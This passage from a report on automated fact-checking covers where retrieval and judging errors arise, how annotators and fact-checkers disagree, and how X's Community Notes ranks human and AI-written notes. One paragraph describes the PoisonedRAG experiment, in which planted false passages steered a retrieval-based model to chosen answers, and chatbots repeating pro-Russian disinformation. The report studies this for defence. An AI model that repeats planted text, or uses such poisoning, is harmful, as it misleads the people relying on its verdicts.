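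Rules like this one overturned the judge's verdict in 18 of the 33 cases. In the other 15, the judge itself declined to decide, often because it required a more explicit statement than the annotators had. For example, it did not infer that a film described as science fiction is not a horror film. On AVeriTeC, it found that some claims had started on satirical or fabricated news sites, but answered that the passages did not address the event itself. In other cases, it had the two counts needed to check a percentage but did not divide them. Claude proposed these explanations after reading the cases, and no person independently validated them. The counts of 18 and 15 come directly from the saved replies.

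In the second condition, the same system checked the same claims against the whole Wikipedia copy for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and against the full collection of 55 million passages from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The table groups the errors on claims that have reference evidence by what happened to that evidence.

| What happened to the reference evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
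|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but it did not reach the judge | 2 | 3 |
| It reached the judge, who gave a wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| A technical failure prevented a verdict | 4 | 2 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

For AVeriTeC in the full collections, "reached the judge" means only that the judge saw a passage from every page the annotators cited, and those may not have been the passages that mattered. Missing evidence also isn't necessarily why a verdict was wrong, since another page may have been good enough. The system was still right on 23 of the 60 claims where the collection lacked a cited page.

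When the system searched all of Wikipedia instead of the small stores, its accuracy fell only on claims labelled "not enough information", from 49 right out of 65 to 14. On claims with reference evidence, it got 101 of 128 right in both settings. For most of the "not enough information" claims, the small stores held nothing on the subject, so the judge could easily detect the lack of evidence. Wikipedia did have something on the subject, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict. The researchers did not examine whether these verdicts were unsupported or rested on evidence that the annotators had missed.

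### How both findings can be true

Usmanova and colleagues attribute most errors to search, while almost all errors in the small-store experiment arose after the search. The two findings are compatible, because replacing retrieved passages with reference evidence is much like moving from full collections to small stores. Scores rose by 14 to 22 points when Usmanova and colleagues switched to reference evidence, and fell by 17 to 29 points when the other study moved from small stores to full collections.

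A simple model shows why the main source of error moves. Let f be the share of claims whose evidence reaches the judge, a the accuracy on those claims, and b the accuracy on the rest, where the judge relies on memory, luck or other evidence. Then

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Suppose a system labels 80% of claims correctly when its search finds the evidence and 45% when it doesn't. These figures are invented but plausible. If the search finds the evidence for 30% of claims, overall accuracy is 55.5%. A perfect search would raise it to 80%, while a judge that was always right when it had the evidence would raise it only to 61.5%. If the search already finds the evidence for 99% of claims, a perfect search would add less than half a point, while a perfect judge would add almost 20 points.

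For a system that searches the open web for claims about current events, f is probably low, and search deserves most of the investment. For a system that compares a sentence with the paper cited in its footnote, f is close to 1, and the judge's errors matter most. But more searching doesn't reliably raise f. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the search agent described earlier was right 54% of the time, compared with 56% for a single search.

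### Larger models, more readings and longer prompts

Developers can also give the judge more computation. In a separate experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the search and gave every judge the same passages, which mixed the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with evidence for other claims on related topics. They chose the 300 claims so that a judge that always gave the same answer would score at most 35%.

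The 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 of the 300 claims. A 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156, because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller judge. When they did give a verdict, the larger judge was right 81% of the time and the smaller one 75%.

With the smaller judge, the majority vote of five readings described earlier gave 196 right answers. The hearing with an auditor gave between 153 and 164, depending on which model took which role, and reached no verdict on almost half the claims. It was more useful as a second opinion. When the hearing's verdict replaced the small judge's wherever the hearing reached one, the combination was right on 195 claims, almost the same as the vote of five and at a similar cost. However, each version of the hearing also overturned between six and eight of the judge's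 correct verdicts.

Using several roles adds little if they make the same mistakes. In an earlier test by the same researchers, with one model in every role, the hearing gave 22 wrong verdicts, all on claims that the single judge also got wrong. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the hearing's verdicts more reliable or more independent of the judge. These results are for compressed models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models that reason at length may perform differently.

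Longer prompts can make models much less accurate. In the experiment that hid the right evidence in text about llamas, Bernardelle and colleagues also asked the models to judge each claim from memory. One model with 7 billion parameters judged 75% of the climate claims correctly from memory, but only 33% when the right evidence was four-fifths of the way through a 16,000-token prompt. The accuracy of a newer model with 32 billion parameters varied far less, and on average it was higher with the evidence than from memory, wherever the evidence appeared in the prompt.

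### Right verdicts and good reasons

A system may reach the right verdict for bad reasons, which matters to anyone who reads the explanation. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study it cites. Expert reviewers had explained what was wrong with each claim. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 marked 75% of the claims as incorrect. With short instructions, it marked only 33%.

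Without the study, GPT-5 marked 85% of the claims as incorrect. It may have remembered public discussion of them, since the expert reviews were on the web. When GPT-5 did have the study, the text may also have misled it, because a claim that distorts a paper uses the paper's own terms and numbers and can look well supported. The test cannot measure false alarms because it contains no true claims, so a model that called everything incorrect would score 100%.

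The researchers then split each explanation into separate lines of argument, each connecting a finding in the study to a named error in reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation. They compared these with the experts' arguments:

- 19% of GPT-5's 158 lines of argument matched one of the experts'.
- Another 63% differed from the experts' but were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.
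- The remaining 18% failed these checks, even though the verdict they supported was correct.

For example, the expert and the model both found a hasty generalisation in a claim about hydroxychloroquine, and the model also flagged that the claim left out relevant findings. This addition passed the checks. If the results are counted by claim instead, GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's on 32% of the 84 claims.

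Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on verdicts, marking only 45% of the claims as incorrect under the same conditions, but 87% of its lines of argument passed the checks. The figures for lines of argument are less reliable than the verdict counts, because GPT-5 extracted the arguments from every explanation, including its own, and was one of the three models that rated them. A member of the research team also checked the arguments against the studies, knowing which model had written each explanation.

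### Why two of the verdicts are so hard

Systems do much worse on "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence" than on "supported" and "refuted". On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY had an F1 of 0.83 for "refuted" and 0.73 for "supported", but only 0.19 for "not enough information" and 0.18 for "conflicting evidence". Of the nine systems that Usmanova and colleagues tested, the one that scored highest on both of these last two verdicts used only the wording of the claim.

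Both labels are rare, so a system gets few examples to learn from and loses little accuracy by ignoring them. They are also harder to establish, because one good passage can show that a claim is supported or refuted, but no passage can show that evidence is missing. The right label also depends on which documents the system can search. For example, "The council has doubled parking fines since 2020" would be "not enough information" for a system that reads only Wikipedia, and "refuted" for one that has found the council's schedule of charges.

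A developer can easily make a model answer "not enough evidence" more often, but the model then also gives that answer when the evidence is sufficient. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment with fixed passages, one judge recognised 42 of the 45 claims that lacked enough evidence by declining to decide on most claims of every kind. It was right on only 99 of the 300. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only passages about other claims, the judges and hearings still reached a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, possibly because the models had memorised some of the answers.

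To reach a verdict of "conflicting evidence", a system must find both sides. If it finds each side of a dispute 70% of the time, independently, it will have both in only 49% of cases. In another 42% it will have one side alone, and a judge that reads that evidence correctly will answer "supported" or "refuted". The verdict is hard to reach even with all the evidence present. On the 45 conflicting claims in the same experiment, the best single judge was right on seven, and none of the hearings was right on any.

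AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label adds to the difficulty because it covers two situations. Sources may contradict one another, or a claim may be accurate but mislead by omission, as "fines fell last year" would if fines had risen for the previous five years. A judge that finds such a claim accurate will tend to label it supported. Human annotators also have trouble telling the labels apart, and in climate research they disagree most about "not enough information".

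These weak verdicts matter because open and disputed questions are where readers most need to be told that nobody knows the answer yet. A checker that can hardly recognise such questions will present some of them as settled.

### How much stronger models would change

Much of this evidence comes from small models that anyone can download. The strongest model in any of the five studies was Claude Opus 4.8, which Usmanova and colleagues tested on two small samples. The table shows the share of claims Opus got right when given the same prompt but different evidence.

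| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 81% | 69% |
| Passages from a keyword search | 38% | 60% |
| Passages from up to two rounds of search | 48% | 56% |
| The reference evidence | 87% | 71% |

With keyword search, this much stronger model did far worse on AVeriTeC than it had with no evidence, which supports the view that a better judge cannot make up for poor search. But the search was crude. It matched words and returned three passages in the first round and eight in the second, which only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims reached. A system built around a commercial search engine might do much better.

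The score without evidence may overstate how well the model would check new claims, which are the ones people most want checked. AVeriTeC came out in 2023 and draws on published fact-checks, so the model's training data may include many of the answers.

Better models seem likely to avoid some of the errors found in small models, such as a judge's reasoning contradicting its verdict or a failure to divide two numbers, although a model with 122 billion parameters also contradicted itself in a few cases. Better models may also write better queries and stop searching at the right time. But they can't retrieve a page that isn't in the collection or a council record that nobody published, and they wouldn't score much higher where the answer key is wrong. Even with the reference evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed with the key on 8 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and 16 of the 55 ClimateCheck claims.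 It is unknown how many of those disagreements were the model's mistakes.

### How many flags are right

To judge how far to trust a flag, a reader needs to know both the checker's accuracy and what share of the claims it checks are false.

Suppose a checker is right on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and it reads 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It flags 45 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right. If 500 of the 1,000 claims are false, it flags 450 false claims and 50 true ones, so 90% of its flags are right.

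In general, if b is the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that the checker flags, and w the share of true claims that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + w(1 − b))

Tests built from the archives of professional fact-checkers contain a very high share of false claims (b). In the ClaimReview sample mentioned earlier, b was 76%, and 97% of this checker's flags would be right. If a tool marked up everything a person reads, a much smaller share of the claims it checked would be false, though nobody knows the exact share. Most of its flags could then be wrong, even if its developers had reported the 97% in good faith.

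The number of true claims wrongly flagged matters most when falsehoods are rare. In the first example, the checker could wrongly flag only five of the 950 true claims if 90% of its flags were to be right while it still caught 45 false claims. It would have to judge about 99.5% of the true claims correctly. Neither overall accuracy nor macro-F1 gives this figure, so a developer would have to report it separately.

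False alarms also affect honest speakers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a politician who makes twenty true statements will be flagged twice on average, and has an 88% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors are independent. This rate is q in the earlier calculation about honest and misleading speakers, and it reduces the reward for honesty.

A checker can make its flags more accurate by withholding them when its confidence is low. If it flags 60% of false claims and 0.5% of true ones, it catches 30 of the 50 false claims with about five false alarms, and 86% of its flags are correct. However, it misses the other 20 false claims, and some readers may take the lack of a flag as approval.

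## What is the right verdict when checkers or sources disagree?

Every accuracy figure so far compares a checker's verdicts with human ones. When the humans disagree among themselves, the score measures how closely the checker matches the people who wrote the answer key, who may be wrong. If the key is wrong on 10% of claims, a checker that judged every claim correctly would score 90%, while one that repeated the key's mistakes and was otherwise correct would score 100%.

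### How far annotators agree

Even experienced people often disagree about whether a claim is true. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, had specialists with fact-checking experience verify about 300 claims from chatbots' answers on politics, using the web and a written standard. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

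The researchers had chosen the claims so that 20% were unsupported. If the specialists marked about 20% of claims "false", two of them answering at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of claims. An alpha of 0.39 then means they disagreed on 0.61 × 32%, or about one claim in five. Experts who sorted the chatbots' sources by type agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.83.

Under the standard, specialists could mark a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and had to mark it "true" otherwise, even if it was ambiguous. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply this rule. Wilde and colleagues built an automated judge to imitate the specialists. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 and usually erred by rejecting claims that the specialists had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that the judge was right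 or had a reasonable objection in 60% of them. One answer, for example, had claimed that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The organisation that built the judge also ran this review, which left out false claims that both the judge and the specialists had accepted.

People agree more when they read the same evidence. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims using the passage behind the original judgement, and all three labels matched on 94% of them. That figure overstates agreement, because an annotator had picked each passage to justify the first label. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on only 78% to 84%, depending on the question.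 They balanced the sample across combinations of labels, so agreement on claims in general may differ.

Professional fact-checkers can agree even less often about social media posts. In *Fact-check?*, three hired fact-checkers judged 188 posts from X and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, about as often as X's chatbot Grok agreed with them.

Developers can correct the labels in a test set, but they have to treat mistakes and ambiguity differently. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to find doubtful labels, and researchers then read those cases. They corrected the mistakes and moved the ambiguous claims into a separate collection. Scores on the cleaned test are more meaningful, but they no longer cover the ambiguous claims that come up in use.

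### Where fact-checking organisations differ

Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claims, which makes them hard to compare. Chloe Lim's 2018 study compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. Only 10% of the statements had ratings from both, according to the summary of her study in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). The two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in between.

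Lee and colleagues ran a larger study, comparing PolitiFact with Snopes, an American site that checks rumours as well as politics. They collected 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles from 2016 to 2022 and used a program to match claims with similar wording. The program found matches for 749 Snopes claims, and the two sites gave the same rating in 521 of those pairs (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

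| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The organisations use different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found no proof either way, and PolitiFact reached a verdict | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose citizenship and face deportation. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American.

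Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree almost completely. That is fair if disagreement means holding incompatible views of the facts, but automated scoring would count more disagreements. A program that copied Snopes's ratings perfectly would match PolitiFact's on about 70% of these pairs, or 75% without the pairs that weren't really the same claim. Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raises the 70% figure only to 74%.

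Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. PolitiFact rated 513 of them "half true" or worse, and 116 of these (22.6%) were missing from the *Post*'s database of more than 30,000 false or misleading claims. Among 109 statements that both organisations rated, the correlation between their severity ratings was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Most differences were one step on the scale. The organisations nearly always agreed on the most outrageous statements, but the *Post* gave almost any rating to those that PolitiFact called "half true". When Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the *Post* gave the claim its worst rating, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had received an award for donating land.

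The study also reports almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but its design made that likely. The *Post*'s database had no true statements, so the researchers could only look for statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true and the *Post* had listed as false. They searched for exact wording and found one out of 64. A better test was a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of those statements and Snopes eight, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on any of them.

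### Does agreement show that fact-checkers are right?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers' whole method was unsound. They objected that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and call predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argued that both practices assume facts are never open to interpretation, so that a politician who reads them differently must be lying. They also objected that fact-checkers choose statements without a scientific procedure.

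Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that their own sample was selective, since it included outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and that they gave no numbers for some of their criticisms. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this consistency as easily as shared access to the truth. Uscinski and two co-authors later asked for clearer definitions in research on misinformation, so that it would not become "political conflict by another name".

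Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot show that checkers are accurate. If two checkers are each right on 80% of true-or-false claims and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Two checkers that are each right on only 60% but always make the same mistakes agree on every claim. Fact-checking organisations aren't fully independent. In one of the pairs that Lee and colleagues studied, PolitiFact's article cited the earlier Snopes check.

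But shared bias is only a possible explanation, and Uscinski would need evidence of it. To look for differences between parties, Markowitz and colleagues repeated their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, but PolitiFact had only 11 suitable statements, far too few to show a bias or rule one out. Amazeen's position is strongest on plain falsehoods about recorded events, which readers can check against the record, and weakest on predictions and disputed causes, such as whether a tax cut produced growth.

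Automated checkers have some of these problems but not others. Selection matters less if a checker examines every claim in a text, but it matters again if a program picks which claims are worth checking. Splitting statements into atomic claims addresses the complaint about merged facts, but it sometimes loses an accusation that depends on the connection between them. Predictions remain a problem unless developers plan for them, because a judge that has to choose from four verdicts will choose one even for "the new fines will close half the shops in town". *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* adds the label "unevaluable" for opinions and other claims that evidence can't settle, and a checker could use the same label for predictions.

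Shared errors are a greater danger with automated checkers than with human ones. Thousands of newsrooms may use checkers built on the same few models and search engines, so a mistake in one of those components would appear in many checkers at once, and users could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checking in journalism*, want to keep fact-checking but accept part of the criticism of it. They trace its weaknesses to three issues: how objective fact-checkers believe their findings to be, which ways of establishing truth a society accepts, and how to handle claims about causes. They propose assessing fact-checks on rigour, presentation and engagement with the audience, and want fact-checkers to admit which parts of their work are subjective. Otherwise, they warn, AI systems may copy the subjective parts too.

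A machine has an advantage here because its developers can write down its subjective choices and change them one at a time. An instruction such as "call a claim refuted if no credible source supports it" can be inspected, and anyone with the software can replace it and count how many verdicts change. Repeating a newsroom's work under a different editorial policy would take months.

### Claims that no single label fits

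Fact-checkers have no common set of verdicts, and *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out that labels such as "half true" are ambiguous. "Half true" can describe a statement with one true part and one false part, or an accurate statement that leaves something out.

A statement can be true but misleading. "Accidents at the junction have halved since the council put up a camera" is accurate if the number fell from two to one, but a reader would learn more from those two figures than from the label "supported".

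Vague claims are hard to judge even for experts with all the evidence they want. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. A checker could collect speeches from all 193 members and still have to decide whether a complaint about the veto counts, and whether silence does. The verdict depends on those decisions, so the checker should state them.

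Some verdicts depend on how a word is defined. Snopes gave a "false" rating to the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, and PolitiFact rated a nearly identical claim "mostly false". Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact was more lenient because that year's spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets, which someone might loosely call pay.

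A verdict can go out of date because the facts change or because new evidence emerges. The statement that congressional salaries haven't changed since 2009 was true in 2022 but will become false when Congress raises them. A database that stores the verdict without its date will then mislead people. On 9 April 2021, Snopes called it "unproven" that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated against Covid-19 days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact called the same claim false. Both verdicts may have been right given the evidence available when they were published. Wilde and colleagues gave their specialists the date of each chatbot answer so that they could judge it by what was known then.

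Finally, many statements mix fact and value. When a reviewer writes that a scientific paper is unimportant because it tests only two models, a checker can verify the number of models but not the paper's importance. People have trouble separating the two kinds of claim. For *PremiseCheck*, two researchers sorted 178 review comments that experts had judged incorrect, deciding whether each was wrong about the facts or in its judgement. They disagreed on 38, and in 17 of those cases one saw a factual error where the other saw poor judgement. A checker can avoid part of this difficulty by checking only the factual premise, as long as it tells the reader that it hasn't checked the conclusion.

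### Evidence that isn't independent

All this assumes that the evidence is sound. A checker that relies on search depends entirely on the pages it finds, and those pages can be flawed in several ways.

When a fact-checking system is tested, its web search may return the published fact-check that supplied the correct label. If this happens for 60% of the claims, and the system is right on 95% of those and 50% of the rest, it will score 77%, although its accuracy on new claims is 50%. Excluding later pages, as Putta and colleagues did, prevents most of this leakage but can miss an earlier check of the same rumour. In ordinary use, a checker should use published fact-checks whenever it finds them.

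Many pages may also repeat the same error. Suppose a news site is three times as likely to print a figure if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that the figure is true by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but if nine of the sites copied the tenth, the odds would only triple. A judge that reads the ten passages can't easily tell which happened. Removing near-duplicates helps with a reprinted press release but not with a rewritten one, so a checker would have to trace each report to its origin, as Forethought's provenance tool is meant to do.

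Someone may also plant false text. In PoisonedRAG, an experiment first published in 2024, researchers added five false passages per question to a collection of millions, and the language model that searched it gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The researchers wrote each passage for one specific question, which is easier than influencing the open web.

On the open web, measurements of how often chatbots repeat disinformation vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian sites that had published millions of articles. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, though some of the questions assumed the false story was true or asked for help spreading it. In a small study of four chatbots, published later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation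 Review*, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The researchers saw little evidence of successful manipulation and suspected that the chatbots referred to those sites when little reliable material was available.

If they are right, planted text is most dangerous for new and obscure claims, which nobody else has written about yet. People also need a checker most for these claims, because professional fact-checkers haven't reached them.

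Restricting a checker to respectable sources offers only partial protection, because a model can cite an excellent source and misreport it. Wilde and colleagues scored four chatbots on the quality of the sources they cited and on the accuracy of their claims. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best sources, with a score of 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.5, which scored 74.3 for its sources. The exact figures are uncertain because the automated judge that counted the false claims, described earlier, tends to reject too much.

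### Alternatives to a single verdict

The "conflicting evidence" label is the simplest remedy, and it suits cases where good sources contradict one another, such as two official statistics that count different things. Checkers rarely use it correctly, as the previous section showed, and people find its boundaries difficult too. For *Fact-check?*, two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded whether each called the post true, false or mixed, or declined to answer. When both chose true or false, they agreed on 99% of the replies. Across all four categories they agreed on 84%, and nearly all the disagreements were about "mixed", even though they only had to identify Grok's conclusion, not judge the claim themselves. The label would work better if developers split it into one label for sources that contradict each other and another for accurate claims that mislead.

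Probabilities suit claims with incomplete evidence. A verdict that a claim is 70% likely to be true is more informative than either "supported" or "not enough information", and the checker's developers can test whether about 70% of such claims turn out true. They can also use disagreement among annotators. If three of four people call a claim false, the target can be a 75% probability that it is false, rather than the majority verdict. The usual penalty is the square of the error, so the penalty is zero for a checker that answers 75% and 0.0625 for one that answers 100%. But probabilities don't suit vague claims. A figure of 60% for the claim about the Security Council could mean that the evidence is thin, or that the claim is true on some readings and false on others, and a reader couldn't tell which.

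Another possibility is to show the evidence and leave out the verdict. Fact-checkers have argued about this for years. Poynter (2017) listed the drawbacks of ratings: readers may notice nothing else, the ratings come from editorial judgement instead of a scientific method, and editors' standards may drift over time. Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, granted that ratings "aren't perfect" but defended them overall.

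The comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact supports showing readers the evidence without a verdict. In 157 of the 228 pairs with different ratings, the difference came from the rating scales or from what each organisation chose to emphasise, so a reader who saw only the evidence would have found little to disagree about. But readers then have to reach their own conclusions, and many won't. Leaving out the verdict also doesn't make a checker neutral, because someone still chooses which passages to show. Without verdicts, developers also lose the easiest way to measure errors.

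Users could also choose the sources. One person might accept only official statistics and court records, and another might add the newspapers they trust. The checker would then report what those sources say about the claim, which is more modest than a verdict on its truth and often more accurate. This works well when people differ over whom to believe, but badly when someone picks sources that always agree with them. Someone who trusts a state-run broadcaster, for example, could include it.

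A checker could guard against this by running the same claim on several sets of sources and showing whether the verdict changes. If official records, the national press and the user's own list all lead to "refuted", the choice of sources hardly matters. If only the user's list leads to "supported", the user learns that the belief depends on those sources. Each extra set requires another search and another reading by the judge, so three sets would take roughly three times as much work as one.

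## What happened when AI checkers were used in public?

A platform that doesn't want to choose the sources itself can leave the decision to its users. X has done this since January 2021 with Community Notes, and since September 2025 it has let AI systems write notes alongside people. Users also ask X's chatbot, Grok, directly, usually by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?" Volunteers vote on a note before the wider public sees it, but nobody reviews Grok's answer before it appears.

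### How Community Notes decides what to show

A contributor writes a short note on a post, cites sources, and marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X's program records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Most contributors rate only a few notes, so these ratings form a huge table that is mostly empty. The program explains each rating it has as a sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, sets out:

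predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term measures how generous a rater generally is. The program calculates each viewpoint as a number from patterns of agreement, without asking anyone about politics. In practice, negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning raters (Li and Bakker, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). The note term is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. X displays the note if this term passes a threshold.

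Suppose 20 people of average generosity rate two notes. Fifteen lean left, with a viewpoint of −1, and five lean right, with a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4.

- Twelve of the 15 on the left and four of the five on the right find the first note helpful. Each side's average is 0.8, so the note's viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.5 (0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8). X displays it.
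- All 15 on the left find the second note helpful, but only one of the five on the right does. The averages are 1.0 and 0.2, which fit a note viewpoint of −0.4 and a note term of 0.3. For the left, 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, and for the right, 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. X doesn't display it.

Sixteen of the 20 raters approved of each note, so a majority vote would have ranked them equally. Ranking by agreement among people who usually disagree is called bridging.

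The real program also pulls every note term towards zero, so that a handful of early enthusiasts can't push a note onto a post. The pull has a fixed strength, while the evidence against it grows with each rating. In a simplified version, a note with n ratings that average d above the other terms gets a note term of

n × d / (n + k)

where k is the strength of the pull. Take d = 0.5, as for the first note, and k = 3. With 5 ratings the note term is 0.31, below the threshold, and with 20 ratings it is 0.43. A note that arrives late and attracts few raters can therefore fail even if everyone who reads it approves.

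### The rules for AI writers

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can run an AI writer on Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, and they built both the system and its most productive AI writer, so they have an interest in showing that it works.

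An AI writer receives lists of posts that users have either requested notes on or questioned by tagging Grok. It must submit 50 notes for automatic checks before contributors see any of its notes. Nearly all the links must work, and almost none of the notes may be abusive. A small model then predicts whether raters would find each note relevant and free of opinion, but none of the checks tests whether a note is true.

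After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on a score. X calculates it by subtracting the number of notes raters found unhelpful from the number they found helpful, then dividing by the total. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500, the maximum. This limits how many bad drafts a writer can send to volunteers, and means that a developer who wants to submit many notes has to optimise for raters' approval.

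AI writers' share of the displayed notes grew quickly. In November 2025, *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of each day's displayed notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, put the share at 11% that December and about 18% in early January. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer alone accounted for 52%.

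### A field test by researchers at MIT

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and wrote it. The system wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

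The AI system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. 42,521 contributors gave these notes 108,169 ratings. The contributors could see which notes came from an AI system, but they were ordinary users rating notes they came across, which is a more realistic test than paying people to compare notes in a survey.

The researchers used a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter, and some notes being better, than others. The table gives its estimates of the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100.

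| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 75.4 | 84.9 | 9.5 |
| Centrist | 78.5 | 88.3 | 9.8 |
| Right-leaning | 72.6 | 73.8 | 1.2 |

In another version of the model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the advantage is 10.4 points for a rater in the centre. The advantage is close to zero among right-leaning raters. In the continuous version it reaches zero at a viewpoint of about +0.55, and beyond that raters prefer the human notes, though such a curve is least reliable at its ends. Li and Bakker write that AI notes did better "across the political spectrum", which is true of the three group averages. But bridging requires approval from both sides, so a note gains little from higher ratings on the left if the right is indifferent.

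X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. A person can write a note as soon as a post appears, whereas X passed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, which put the AI notes at a disadvantage because the pull towards zero is stronger for notes with fewer ratings.

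To test this explanation, the researchers kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and reran X's scoring program. The AI notes had a higher average note term than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18. The program would have displayed 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both rates are low because only about eight ratings per note remained. The test supports the view that raters consider AI notes at least as good as human notes, but it doesn't establish that X would have displayed more of them if they had arrived on time.

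The advantage also looks smaller when the same person judges both notes on a post. In 71.0% of such comparisons, the rater scored them equally. The AI note got the better rating in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human ones (58.2% compared with 51.2%) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4% compared with 22.3%). The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, who most often linked to other posts on X. Among the complaints made more often about AI notes, the most common was that the post didn't need a note, which critical raters ticked for 36.6% of AI notes and 25.7% of human ones. The AI writer had often taken a joke or an opinion literally, as the annotators of climate posts did with irony.

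Its advantage was greatest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts containing AI-generated images or video, which it had no tool for detecting.

### The company's own writer

SpaceXAI's Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, one trained on past notes and ratings to write notes that raters are likely to find helpful. Each version drafts up to three notes on a post, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After a note is posted, another model checks its ratings every 60 seconds and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems bound to fail.

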